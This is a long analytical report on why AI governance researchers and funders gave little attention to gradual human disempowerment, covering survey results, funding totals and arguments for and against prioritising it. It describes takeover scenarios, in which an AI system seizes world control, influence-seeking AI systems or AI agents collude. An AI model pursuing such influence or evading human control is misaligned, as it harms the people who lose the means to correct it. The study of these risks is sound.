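The critic accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and expects automation to concentrate economic power heavily. The critic also agrees that states would have less reason to care about citizens whose work had no value. A set of essays on the "intelligence curse", a name that echoes the "resource curse" of oil-rich countries, makes this argument. The critic denies only that the owners and rulers would lose power too. If researchers have solved alignment, the critic considers that outcome about ten times less likely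 than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The two sides largely agree about whether most people could lose their political influence. Unlike in a coup, a small group could end up with nearly all the power without trying to seize control, because it let markets and competition run.

To remedy the tax problem, the critic suggests that a government could use taxes on AI to give every citizen some capital, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income and wouldn't need the state to redistribute money every year. But they would still depend on courts and police to protect their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite Korinek and Stiglitz for the possibility that AI could leave people too weak to defend their property rights.

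The other proposed protection is access to good advice. If researchers solve alignment, the leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask truthful, highly capable AI advisers where events were heading. The critic thinks these leaders would want to know, and that, as a few dozen people who deal with one another repeatedly, they could agree to stop before they lost control.

The notes also contain a strong reply, in which the critic tries to make the best possible case for the thesis. In this scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop offering models whose warnings make the industry look bad. Governments want advisers that justify keeping up with their rivals. Some people still use honest AI, but the others treat its warnings as political attacks and outvote the people who use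 it.

Agreements between countries might fail too. Before trusting a rival's AI to keep a promise, a country would want its own AI to inspect the rival's training data and code. The rival would refuse because the inspecting AI might pass on its secrets. The critic found the case "more convincing than I expected", but still doubted that market pressure would suppress every warning, since companies could at least keep truthful models for their own use.

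Other defenders argue that even a perfectly aligned adviser might not help much, because checking that it can be trusted would be slow and expensive, and a company or army that skipped the checks would get ahead of one that didn't. Honest advice is also more useful to rulers than to everyone else. An adviser could tell a citizen exactly how the government was ignoring her, but she would have few ways to make it stop if she couldn't strike, withhold taxes or refuse to serve.

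Much of this dispute depends on what "aligned" means, as Critch and Christiano's did. If an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants, people could lose influence even after developers solve alignment, and *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes this as the default outcome. If "aligned" means that AI serves the interests of humanity as a whole, solving alignment would remove the danger almost by definition, but that definition doesn't explain why companies and states would build such systems.

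Kulveit and colleagues also disagree with their critic about whether people should keep control at all. The critic considers people selfish and often incompetent, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to an aligned AI that would make them better. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if the decisions turned out badly, people could no longer take them back, though they don't claim that human institutions are just.

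### Would elections hold?

A different defence relies on democratic institutions. In *Liberalism Forever* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that writers on the far future, including Kulveit and colleagues, underestimate markets and democracy. They compare these writers to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrialisation and predicted a crisis. Instead, democracies built welfare states, and wages rose far above the level of Marx's time.

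One of Goldstein and Salib's arguments uses selectorate theory, which explains a leader's policies by the number of supporters the leader needs. Suppose a ruler has $1 million to spend and needs ten supporters. The ruler can give each of them $100,000, which works well for buying loyalty. A leader with the same budget who needs 5,001 of 10,000 voters could give each of them only about $200, so a school or road worth more than $200 to every voter is a cheaper way to stay in power. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why automation would change this calculation.

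The calculation holds as long as elections decide who rules. Both Garfinkel and Kulveit et al. question whether that would last, because they expect elites to have less reason to accept elections once they no longer need other people's labour or fear a revolt. Goldstein and Salib address this when they discuss a model by Acemoglu and Robinson, in which the rich can't credibly promise to keep sharing their wealth after the danger of revolt has passed, so they give the poor the vote because it is hard to take back.

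Goldstein and Salib concede that elites would have no special reason to share if the chance of revolution fell to zero, but they give two reasons why it might not. Technology could put powerful weapons within reach of ordinary citizens, which would give leaders more to fear from the public. AI agents might also have goals of their own and demand a share, which would force leaders to keep bargaining.

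Neither reason is very reassuring. The first relies on the spread of weapons that terrorists could also get, a risk von Knebel mentions when discussing cheap autonomous drones. The second would help AI agents, but it isn't clear that people would gain anything from a bargain between their rulers and those agents. The point about Marx is stronger, since few people in his time could have predicted how democracies would respond. But workers in those democracies could strike, and their countries needed them as soldiers, and automation might remove both conditions.

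Goldstein and Salib think liberal institutions may need radical changes, for example to deal with AI voters that can easily copy themselves.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

The first discussion took place mainly on forums. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up post from February 2025, described common reactions to the thesis as a shell game, in which a specialist in one system assumes that some other system will handle the problem. Earlier episodes fit this description. Shah expected courts and antitrust authorities to handle the problems that alignment did not solve, while Korinek and Stiglitz proposed taxes and left the political questions to others.

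The post guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking the problem seriously, and said it would be hard to get a grant for because it crosses several disciplines. One reader stopped after the summary because the scenario seemed unlikely. Another thought the problem drew little interest because people preferred threats that were less vague and easier to start working on, and asked for a detailed account of what a state might look like in five years. A commenter on the forum announcement of *Gradual Disempowerment* also wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

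Governance researchers then began to take up the thesis. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), written at AIGI in Oxford, included "gradual loss of control" among six commonly discussed catastrophic risks. AI companies typically test for three of the others: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Chin also noted that researchers often neglect second-order effects, such as the political breakdown that might follow mass unemployment.

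Von Knebel wrote the paper at Forethought in Oxford and presented it at a conference on safe and ethical AI. Goldstein and Salib's defence of democracy came from an institute that specialises in AI law. Douglas, Duvenaud and Kasirzadeh, along with many others, co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has a chapter on human autonomy. Within about a year, the thesis had therefore reached people who advise governments.

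GovAI was slower to take it up. None of the main publications it listed for 2025 is clearly about people losing political influence.

Many of Kulveit and colleagues' proposals were for measurements. They proposed tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major business decisions made mainly by AI, and how much of what people read and watch is made by other people. For politics, they suggested measuring how complex laws are and how far courts, ministries and security forces rely on AI. These political measures are rough, because laws were hard to read long before AI and a ministry could use AI heavily while still doing what voters wanted.

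*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, a workshop paper by Sahoo (2026), uses a simulation to estimate that people's capacity to govern would pass a point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards. The estimates aren't based on observations of any government, so they illustrate how the process might work but don't show how fast it would happen.

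Kulveit and colleagues also proposed limits on what AI may own or decide, taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic procedures, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. They expected the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that adopts such a rule alone may fall behind. They wrote that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the research was still at a "beta" stage.

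## What did people in the field and their funders say mattered most?

When three researchers surveyed their colleagues in 2020, respondents thought a slow loss of human influence was about as likely to cause an AI catastrophe as a sudden takeover, a war or deliberate misuse. The small number of governance papers on slow structural risk therefore doesn't show that people in the field thought it unlikely. To write about a danger they take seriously, researchers also need a workable question and funding. Funders have put little identifiable money into slow structural risk, and the largest of them asked mainly for work on misuse and loss of control.

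### Five routes to catastrophe

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) ran the survey and reported it in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56 per cent) replied. Most of those they approached worked at leading organisations in the field, and some were independent. The organisations included CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, CSET, Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the field, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit then known for alignment research.

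Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been responsible. A sixth option covered everything else.

| Scenario | Description | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world | Accident |
| Influence-seeking | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people go extinct or lose all influence | Accident |
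| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence | Slow structural risk, combined with an alignment failure |
| War | Developments in AI help to cause a catastrophic war between humans | Competitive structural risk |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | Misuse |

The second and third scenarios are the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. For war, Clarke and his co-authors referred respondents to Dafoe's 2018 agenda.

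The median estimates for the five scenarios all fell between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the means between 15 and 18 per cent. Respondents therefore considered the slow scenario about as likely as any of the other four. The slow scenario and war together received about a third of the total on average, so structural risk was a large part of what respondents feared. "Other scenarios" received the highest estimates, with a median of 20 per cent and a mean of 25 per cent. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never appeared in public.

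The averages are close together partly because the respondents disagreed so much. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave an answer of 70 per cent or more, and 89 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to at least two of the options. Answers for the superintelligence scenario differed from the mean by an average of 13 percentage points. That figure would have been about 28 if the respondents had split evenly into six groups, each completely certain of a different option. The respondents also had little confidence in their answers. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one would be about the odds of a fair die).

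The survey may overstate concern about the slow scenario. That scenario required people to lose only "some influence" over the future, a lower bar than extinction or the loss of all influence. Respondents were also supposed to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the people who rated this one may have found it unusually interesting.

But the wording also leaves out much of slow structural risk. In the survey's version, people lose influence because AI systems pursue the wrong goals. A respondent who thought people could lose their political leverage even if AI was aligned, as Garfinkel argued the following year, could only record that worry under "other scenarios". The survey therefore didn't measure how likely researchers thought gradual disempowerment was if AI was aligned.

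The three researchers did not publish their full paper at the time, but the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes more of it. The median respondent put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 per cent. If about a tenth to a sixth of that came from the slow scenario, a typical respondent would have given that scenario a 1 to 2 per cent chance. That is a low probability, but a large one for a permanent loss.

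According to Astral Codex Ten, people who worked on government and policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while technical people were somewhat more worried about the failure to solve hard optimisation problems. The difference was roughly 10 per cent versus 15 per cent, read from graphs that were hard to read precisely. If the difference is real, it is a problem for leaving structural risk to governance researchers, because they leaned towards its competitive form, while the slow form Christiano had described was closer to what worried their technical colleagues.

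The superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents considered it no more likely, and 69 per cent of them had lowered their estimate of its likelihood since entering the field. Clarke and his two co-authors therefore saw a lot of value in working out the less familiar scenarios in detail. They acknowledged that the disagreement might also mean this work was difficult, but thought few people had tried it.

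### Which goals deserved funding?

Two years later, researchers at the think tank Rethink Priorities ran the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. They wrote to 229 people they thought knowledgeable about AI governance with a view to the very long term, and 107 replied. Respondents described their "theory of victory", meaning a high-level plan for how humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI with lasting good results. They also said how they would feel about money going to each of 53 intermediate goals. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce existential risk from AI accidents" but broader than a single project. In global health, cheaper malaria vaccines would be an intermediate goal.

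Rethink Priorities left the ratings out of its public announcement and put them in a separate folder, which readers at first had to ask to see. It also set rules on how they could share the contents. The announcement doesn't show whether any of the 53 goals concerned slow structural risk, or which goals respondents rated highest. It does show that every goal had to be a way of "reducing extreme AI risk", so a respondent could have supported work on wages or political influence only as a means to that end.

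The answers date from October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT made AI an urgent issue for governments. Within a year, legislators were considering some measures that had seemed out of reach that autumn, such as binding rules for the largest models. So even a complete ranking would be a poor guide to what the same people wanted in 2024.

### From laboratories to concentrated power

The surveys after the chatbot boom had different aims. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), the GovAI survey of 51 experts, covered only what the leading AI laboratories should do, so it can't be used to judge how much the experts worried about harms that no single laboratory could prevent.

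Interviews give a better idea of what specialists feared when nobody restricted the subject. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which the research organisation FAR.AI published, the most common account of an existential disaster was a takeover by unaligned AI. Some interviewees explicitly rejected the assumptions behind that account. Others took a more structural view and stressed instability, extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or gradual human disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues published their thesis under that last name several months later. The remedies interviewees discussed, however, were mostly technical solutions, a stronger safety culture among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a more basic science of AI. None of these is specific to inequality or the loss of political influence, though regulation could affect both. Interviewees were most excited about research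 on governance and technical work on understanding what happens inside models and testing them from outside.

By 2025, concentrated power had become a higher priority. Specialists in MIT's Delphi study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, rated it almost as dangerous as AI's most hazardous capabilities. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, places it among the world's most pressing problems, in the organisation's highest priority category. The guide describes the replacement of human workers as one way this could happen and warns of "the political disempowerment of almost all humans". 80,000 Hours still ranks takeover by power-seeking AI first.

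Concentrated power partly overlaps with slow structural risk. It includes a coup by a few people who control advanced AI, which would be misuse, and it leaves out the possibility that even the AI's owners eventually lose control. Someone who ranks concentrated power highly may be thinking mainly of a coup.

### What Open Philanthropy was looking for

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, began to fund AI governance in about 2015. Luke Muehlhauser, who led this grantmaking, explained its difficulties in a frank essay, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). He could not find enough good opportunities to spend the money as fast as the foundation wanted, and he named three bottlenecks:

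- Few people shared the foundation's concern for the very long term. He guessed that there were a few thousand in the world, and far fewer with the skills to work on AI governance.
- Nobody knew which intermediate goals were worth pursuing, or even which would do more good than harm.
- It was hard to turn the big strategic questions into projects that researchers outside the community could carry out.

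Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, and reported "very little consensus". They disagreed about whether faster AI progress made catastrophe more or less likely. They also disagreed about the most likely paths to catastrophe, a disagreement Clarke and his co-authors had found too. He suspected that they agreed less than they had a few years earlier.

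So the foundation paid for things that would be useful under many assumptions: research into how AI might develop, scholarships and career advice, and training for people who might later have influence. It also backed the few goals it considered clearly worthwhile. His two examples were particular lines of alignment research and wider awareness of how hard it is to be sure that a complex AI system is safe and secure. Both concern the reliability of AI systems. In 2021 the main funder of AI governance hardly had a settled list of better causes, so it was not rejecting slow structural risk in favour of one.

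His career advice did favour some risks over others. He recommended preparing for an "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years when people would make the most important decisions. He thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, and expected many of the decisions to fall to national security and technology officials in a few countries, AI companies with very large computing resources, and perhaps a few chipmakers. This advice would prepare people to work on races and frontier models better than on slow structural risk, which has no comparable crunch time.

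Muehlhauser knew the literature on slower change. He included Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* in a short list of the research since 2015 that he had found most informative, and Kulveit and colleagues later treated the book as a forerunner of their own thesis. The other items were forecasts of AI progress and economic growth, and CSET's studies of the chip supply chain.

### The call for governance proposals

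Open Philanthropy (2024) opened a public call for AI governance proposals in July 2024. By then it had a clearer idea of what it wanted, and Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* lists six subjects:

- **technical governance**, such as control over computing power, tests of models, and cybersecurity for their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training
- **government policy**, in enough detail for officials to debate and adopt
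- **company policy**, such as safety frameworks and outside audits
- **international governance**
- **law**, including liability and antitrust
- **strategic analysis**, including research on how AI might cause a catastrophe

Some work on slow structural risk could fit the list. Antitrust law bears on concentrated economic power, and a study of gradual disempowerment could count as strategic analysis. Coefficient Giving would also consider exceptional proposals on other subjects if they addressed catastrophic risk.

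But the call gives two examples of how AI might cause catastrophic harm within about 15 years: malicious people could misuse it, or its makers could lose control of autonomous systems. These are the misuse and accident categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had found too narrow in 2019. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that many projects might improve "outcomes from increasingly wide societal adoption of AI systems", but said it was focusing on catastrophes of the sort it had described. An applicant who wanted to study how automation weakens citizens would have had difficulty arguing that the work fit this focus.

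The criteria also favoured work that bears directly on decisions. Good projects would have a realistic scope and often a specific audience, and applicants were asked to consider whether any plausible result would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. These conditions are sensible for a grant, but they suit a proposal for licensing frontier models much better than a study of why states listen to their citizens.

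First grants were typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year, for one or two years. Established organisations received more. In 2025 the foundation recommended $11.5 million over two years for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which works on AI policy and standards, compute governance and international governance, according to *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* in Longterm Wiki's grants database.

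The call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving expected its spending on AI governance to keep growing that year, but wanted its staff to spend more time finding gaps themselves instead of waiting for applications. That could help research on slow structural risk, if the staff count it as one of the gaps.

### A research agenda for a world in a hurry

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, has much the same emphasis as the foundation's funding call. Barnett and Scher belong to the technical governance team at MIRI, which shifted its focus from alignment research towards policy in 2023. They catalogued about 400 questions and named four core risks: loss of control to misaligned AI, misuse, war between great powers, and the lock-in of bad values or of a global authoritarian regime.

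They treat racing as worsening the four risks. Their list of the most important questions includes how to reduce races between countries and between American companies. Most of the other questions concern chips, security, model capabilities, and the design of an "off switch", or the legal and technical means to halt AI development worldwide. None concern wages, ownership or the slow loss of political influence.

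Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures on each core risk. They rate the global halt they favour as "low" risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but "mid" for lock-in, the same rating they give today's light regulation. They also count "slow societal disruption" among the halt's advantages. A halt would give workers and governments more time to adjust, so people worried about slow structural risk could support it for that reason. But Barnett and Scher expect superintelligence in the 2020s or 2030s and consider loss of control its default outcome, which would leave little time for anyone to lose influence gradually.

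Dafoe's 2018 agenda put labour displacement and inequality first in its list of risks. Neither appears among MIRI's core risks or the six subjects in Coefficient Giving's call. Both lists are narrower than Dafoe's but contain far more detailed proposals, especially on computing power.

### Who paid for structural work?

The clearest exception among funders is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In 2024 it offered up to $4 million for projects on concentrated power. In *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which describes the programme, FLI warned that AI could leave most people "economically irrelevant and politically impotent", an outcome much like gradual disempowerment. Its suggested topics included publicly controlled AI, assistants loyal to their individual users, new ways to find out what the public wants, and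 income redistribution in "a world of unvalued labour".

FLI made 13 awards and had expected to give each project between $100,000 and $500,000. It funded two news organisations to investigate how AI companies gain political influence. Other grants paid for an index of how AI helps governments concentrate power, a model for forecasting when power structures might become permanent, and a framework for weighing national security in antitrust cases about AI. One grant went to research on safeguards that users can't easily remove from freely downloadable models, a topic that is mostly about misuse. Most of the 13 projects were about who controls AI, information and the state, with less attention to what happens to people whose work has lost its value.

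FLI also said the programme's first aim was to find out who was working on the problem at all, an unusual reason to fund research. It called the projects "early efforts" in what it hoped would become a field. A funder has a motive to present its subject as new, but FLI would hardly have needed a public call to find the specialists in model testing.

The British government used language that sounds even closer to structural risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* defines its subject as the broader risks to society from the use of AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". The institute announced a grants programme at the Seoul summit in 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports an initial £4 million, due to rise to £8.5 million. But when the programme opened, the government's *Research programme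 to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* gave deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks as its examples, all of which involve misuse.

UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists the 20 teams, from more than 300 applicants, that received up to £200,000 each. Many of the projects make AI safer in a particular setting, such as hospitals, courts, dangerous industrial sites or self-driving cars. At least three belong with the research on groups of agents, because they study how AI agents compete or cooperate, including whether they might collude without anyone intending it. The projects grouped under "protecting workers" cover the effect of automation on operators' skills, training in AI risks for union members, and the use of AI by local government. No title among the 20 mentions wages, ownership or political influence. The programme mostly used "systemic"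 to mean that AI was entering important systems, and much less to mean that those systems might stop serving people.

### How the sums compare

Technical research received far more money. In its 2025 call for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months across 21 research areas. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's funding for technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

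| Programme | Period | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: technical safety, security and field-building | 2024 | $168 million |
| Coefficient Giving: the same work | 2025 | $351 million |
| Open Philanthropy: call for technical safety research (may overlap with the 2025 total above) | 2025 | about $40 million planned |
| UK AI Security Institute: systemic safety grants | from 2024 | £4 million, planned to reach £8.5 million |
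| FLI: concentrated power | from 2024 | up to $4 million |

If the British programme spent its full £8.5 million (roughly $11 million), FLI spent its $4 million, and every project counted as research on slow structural risk, the total would be about $15 million, or around 3 per cent of what Coefficient Giving alone committed to the work in the first two rows. The true share for these two programmes is much lower, because most of their projects are about something else. In the 2020 survey, the average respondent put between 15 and 18 per cent of their probability on the slow scenario.

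The comparison is rough. Coefficient Giving's totals don't separate out governance, and some of its governance money may well have supported slow structural work indirectly. As GovAI's main funder, for example, it probably helped pay for GovAI's small economics team. The table also leaves out money from universities and public research councils, which pay economists to study automation. The philanthropic adviser Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, but that sum isn't divided by type of risk. Still, these omissions would have to be very large to close the gap.

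The survey's probabilities do not by themselves show where money should go. Soon after the survey's release, a reader calculated from the results that work on cooperation would be about half as important as work on the hardest version of alignment, a far smaller difference than the reader had expected. One of the survey's authors advised against such calculations because the respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and no field of research matches a single scenario. Better cooperation, for example, might prevent both a war and a catastrophic alignment failure. The author thought it would be much more useful to compare specific plans, but funders had few of these for slow structural risk.

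## Were there good reasons to give slow structural risk less attention?

Researchers can believe a danger is real and still think one more person would do more good working on something else. Doing little work on slow structural risk may therefore have been sensible. The best reasons for it apply to the years after 2022, when AI was advancing quickly and governments wanted advice. Those reasons justify giving slow structural risk a minority of the field's effort, but not leaving it to a handful of people.

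### Sudden dangers first

The argument from urgency has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI that could take over the world, or help someone kill millions of people, may arrive within a few years.
2. If it causes a catastrophe, people will have no influence left to lose slowly.
3. If it doesn't, people will have extremely capable AI that does what they want, and can use it to solve the slower problems.
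4. Researchers should therefore work on the sudden dangers now and leave the slow ones until later.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine a similar argument in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and accept it for some problems. For example, there is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster. But waiting fails if a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it, or if the chance to solve it disappears first.

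Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with power. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. A tax on AI profits will likewise meet less resistance before anyone knows which shareholders would pay it. New institutions also take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that very capable AI would always speed this up. Access to such AI might also be limited to the leaders of AI companies or a few influential people in one country.

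Premises 2 and 3 also assume that the future will be either extremely good or catastrophic. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that an exclusive focus on existential risk makes sense if those are the likely futures. Slow structural risk could lead to something in between, such as a rich society in which most people have little say.

The first premise depends on when very capable AI will arrive, which nobody knows. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord warns against planning for a single year. Daniel Kokotajlo is a leading voice among those who expect very capable AI soon, yet Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast leaves a 37 per cent chance that it arrives after the next US presidential term, which ends in January 2033. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from three years to a hundred. He wants governments and academics to prepare more for early arrival,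 but he thinks people who already work on AI risk prepare for it heavily and may even be betting on it.

Urgency is a poor explanation for why slow structural risk got less attention before 2022. Ord reports that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. At the start of that period, the typical forecaster expected decades of warning, which would have left time to study slow change.

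### Research that somebody would read

Policy research does good only if somebody acts on it. After 2022, a paper on testing frontier models could affect a law within a year or two, while a paper on slow structural risk might have had no readers in government.

This is a strong argument about 2023, but the history of AI governance shows its limits. Ord recalls not knowing what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they met ten years ago. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, "in high demand from many different governments". Governments could find these people because Dafoe and others had started work before there was much demand for it.

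Demand may shift again. Ord suggests that by 2035 unemployment could be in double digits and the public could feel very strongly about AI. Ministers would then want to know how to protect people who had lost their economic value, and good answers would depend on research begun years earlier.

A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* claimed that academic economics and the other social sciences have almost no influence on major governments' AI policies. If so, even good research on slow structural risk might achieve little. But the commenter also thought that the governance teams inside large AI companies had hardly any influence on their employers, so this doubt applies to much of the field, not only to work on slow structural risk.

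### Leaving it to other disciplines

Economists and political scientists greatly outnumber AI governance researchers. If their work on automation and democracy covered slow structural risk, a governance researcher would have added little by joining them and could have done more good on a subject they ignored, such as testing frontier models.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) gives some support to the case for leaving the subject to specialists. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group used social science only superficially. For example, they say little about how people interpret a new technology, although interpretation can change what happens. If customers wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Sociologists have written about such self-fulfilling beliefs since the 1920s, and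 historians of technology have long studied how societies resist or redirect inventions.

But apart from the economists who modelled incomes under full automation, researchers in these disciplines mostly did not apply their tools to the extreme case, in which states and companies no longer need people's work. Jedlička's own paper came out in August 2026, well over a year after *Gradual Disempowerment*, and he wrote it in response to scenarios that people working on AI had proposed.

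The premise is therefore mostly true of wages but mostly false of political influence. If specialists had the right skills but weren't studying the question, the sensible response was to recruit some of them. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours now recommends something close to this in its profile of gradual disempowerment, which lists history, sociology and political science among the most relevant backgrounds.

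### Would people correct the harm in time?

A slow harm gives people time to respond. This is a reason to postpone research only if people notice the harm before it becomes permanent, are able to resist it, and succeed.

Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance. He objects that both scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse. People who lose out from a technology often organise against it. English textile workers attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rural rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, striking American screenwriters demanded protection from AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI so differently that the same decline is unlikely to happen everywhere.

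His examples are less reassuring about whether resistance works. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed scripts, and full automation would remove that kind of power. Jedlička doesn't expect a peaceful correction either. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could by itself cause a sudden break in social life, which he calls a "social singularity". He also thinks conflict between people who depend on AI and people who have lost out from it could be severe. A government that waits for the public to correct slow harms may face that conflict too.

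People may also fail to notice the harm, or fail to agree on its cause. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. When a vehicle crashes, the harm is fairly easy to trace to a faulty product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Slow structural risk is much more like social media than like a car crash. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly warns that small losses of human control in armed forces could go undetected until people have already given up their authority.

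*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have little influence and no realistic way to regain it. A society could therefore score badly on a measure of current influence and still recover, or score well while losing the means of recovery. In one scenario Sahoo suggests, institutions come to treat human deliberation as a burdensome delay and hand more decisions to AI, and officials lose the skills to make those decisions themselves, until nobody can challenge the results.

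It is reasonable to expect people to correct early job losses, because those affected can still vote and strike. The argument is much weaker for a loss of political influence, because people need that influence to correct anything else.

### No obvious place to begin

Researchers need questions they can answer, and in 2018 nobody had turned the slow loss of influence into a list of them. Anyone who took up the subject risked producing only more vague warnings. Even people who accept an argument may not act on it. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* had supported many ideas but never found time to return to them, and thought that a writer must show why readers should drop their current work.

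Ord made a more general case for waiting in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. People who start early may choose the wrong problem, because distant problems are hard to see clearly, and they lack tools that will exist later. He thought specific research done decades too early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But he thought work that sets a field's direction or helps it grow might be worth ten times as much if people do it early. Such work includes research into whether a risk is credible. On this reasoning, the field needed a small group in 2018 to work out what the questions were, and a larger programme only if that group found good ones.

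Slow structural risk also had few research questions partly because few researchers worked on it. Work on AI misalignment was once similarly undeveloped. MacAskill, who took part in seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, told 80,000 Hours that he does his current work partly because he saw how much the early foundational research on misalignment had achieved.

Once researchers took up gradual disempowerment, they soon found things to study. Kulveit and his co-authors wanted to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and to find the points beyond which the loss of influence becomes critical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in people's real use of chatbots, such as a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that aren't really their own. It links these signs to gradual disempowerment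 by arguing that if teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people who work alone, but the assistants distort their users' values, important work could drift away from what people want before any AI acts independently.

Nobody could have done that study in 2018, because few people had conversations with capable chatbots. This supports Ord's point about waiting for better tools. But von Knebel's review of why democracies survive relied mainly on existing historical research, and someone could have started it years earlier.

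### One more researcher

A simple calculation helps to show which of these reasons matters most. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose that 80 researchers work on frontier models and five on slow structural risk. Returns diminish because the first people to arrive take the most useful questions. To represent this, let every doubling of the number of researchers bring the same benefit, so that each further gain needs more people than the last. If *n* people already work on a subject, and doubling their number would cut the chance of catastrophe by *D* percentage points, one more researcher cuts it by

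D × log₂((n + 1) / n)

Suppose also that doubling research on slow structural risk would achieve only a fifth as much as doubling research on frontier models, because the questions about structural risk are vaguer and fewer officials want the answers.

| Invented example | Frontier models | Slow structural risk |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers already at work (*n*) | 80 | 5 |
| Benefit of doubling their number (*D*) | 1 percentage point | 0.2 percentage points |
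| Benefit of one more researcher | 0.018 percentage points | 0.053 percentage points |

An extra researcher does about three times as much good on slow structural risk as on frontier models, even though progress there is harder. But the best split of all 85 people would be about 71 on frontier models and 14 on slow structural risk, so most of them should stay where they are.

The advice to the new researcher would reverse if doubling the work on slow structural risk cut the chance of catastrophe by only 0.05 points. One more person working on that risk would then cut the chance by 0.013 points, less than they would by working on frontier models. The advice would also reverse if academics elsewhere were already doing the equivalent of 11 or more researchers' work on the same risk. That depends largely on whether university research on wages and democracy counts as research on the extreme case,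 and most of it probably doesn't.

The formula also assumes that returns diminish from the start. In a new subject, the first person may achieve very little without colleagues to criticise drafts and share the work. A funder might then need to support a whole group before seeing any benefit.

### Who should have worked on what?

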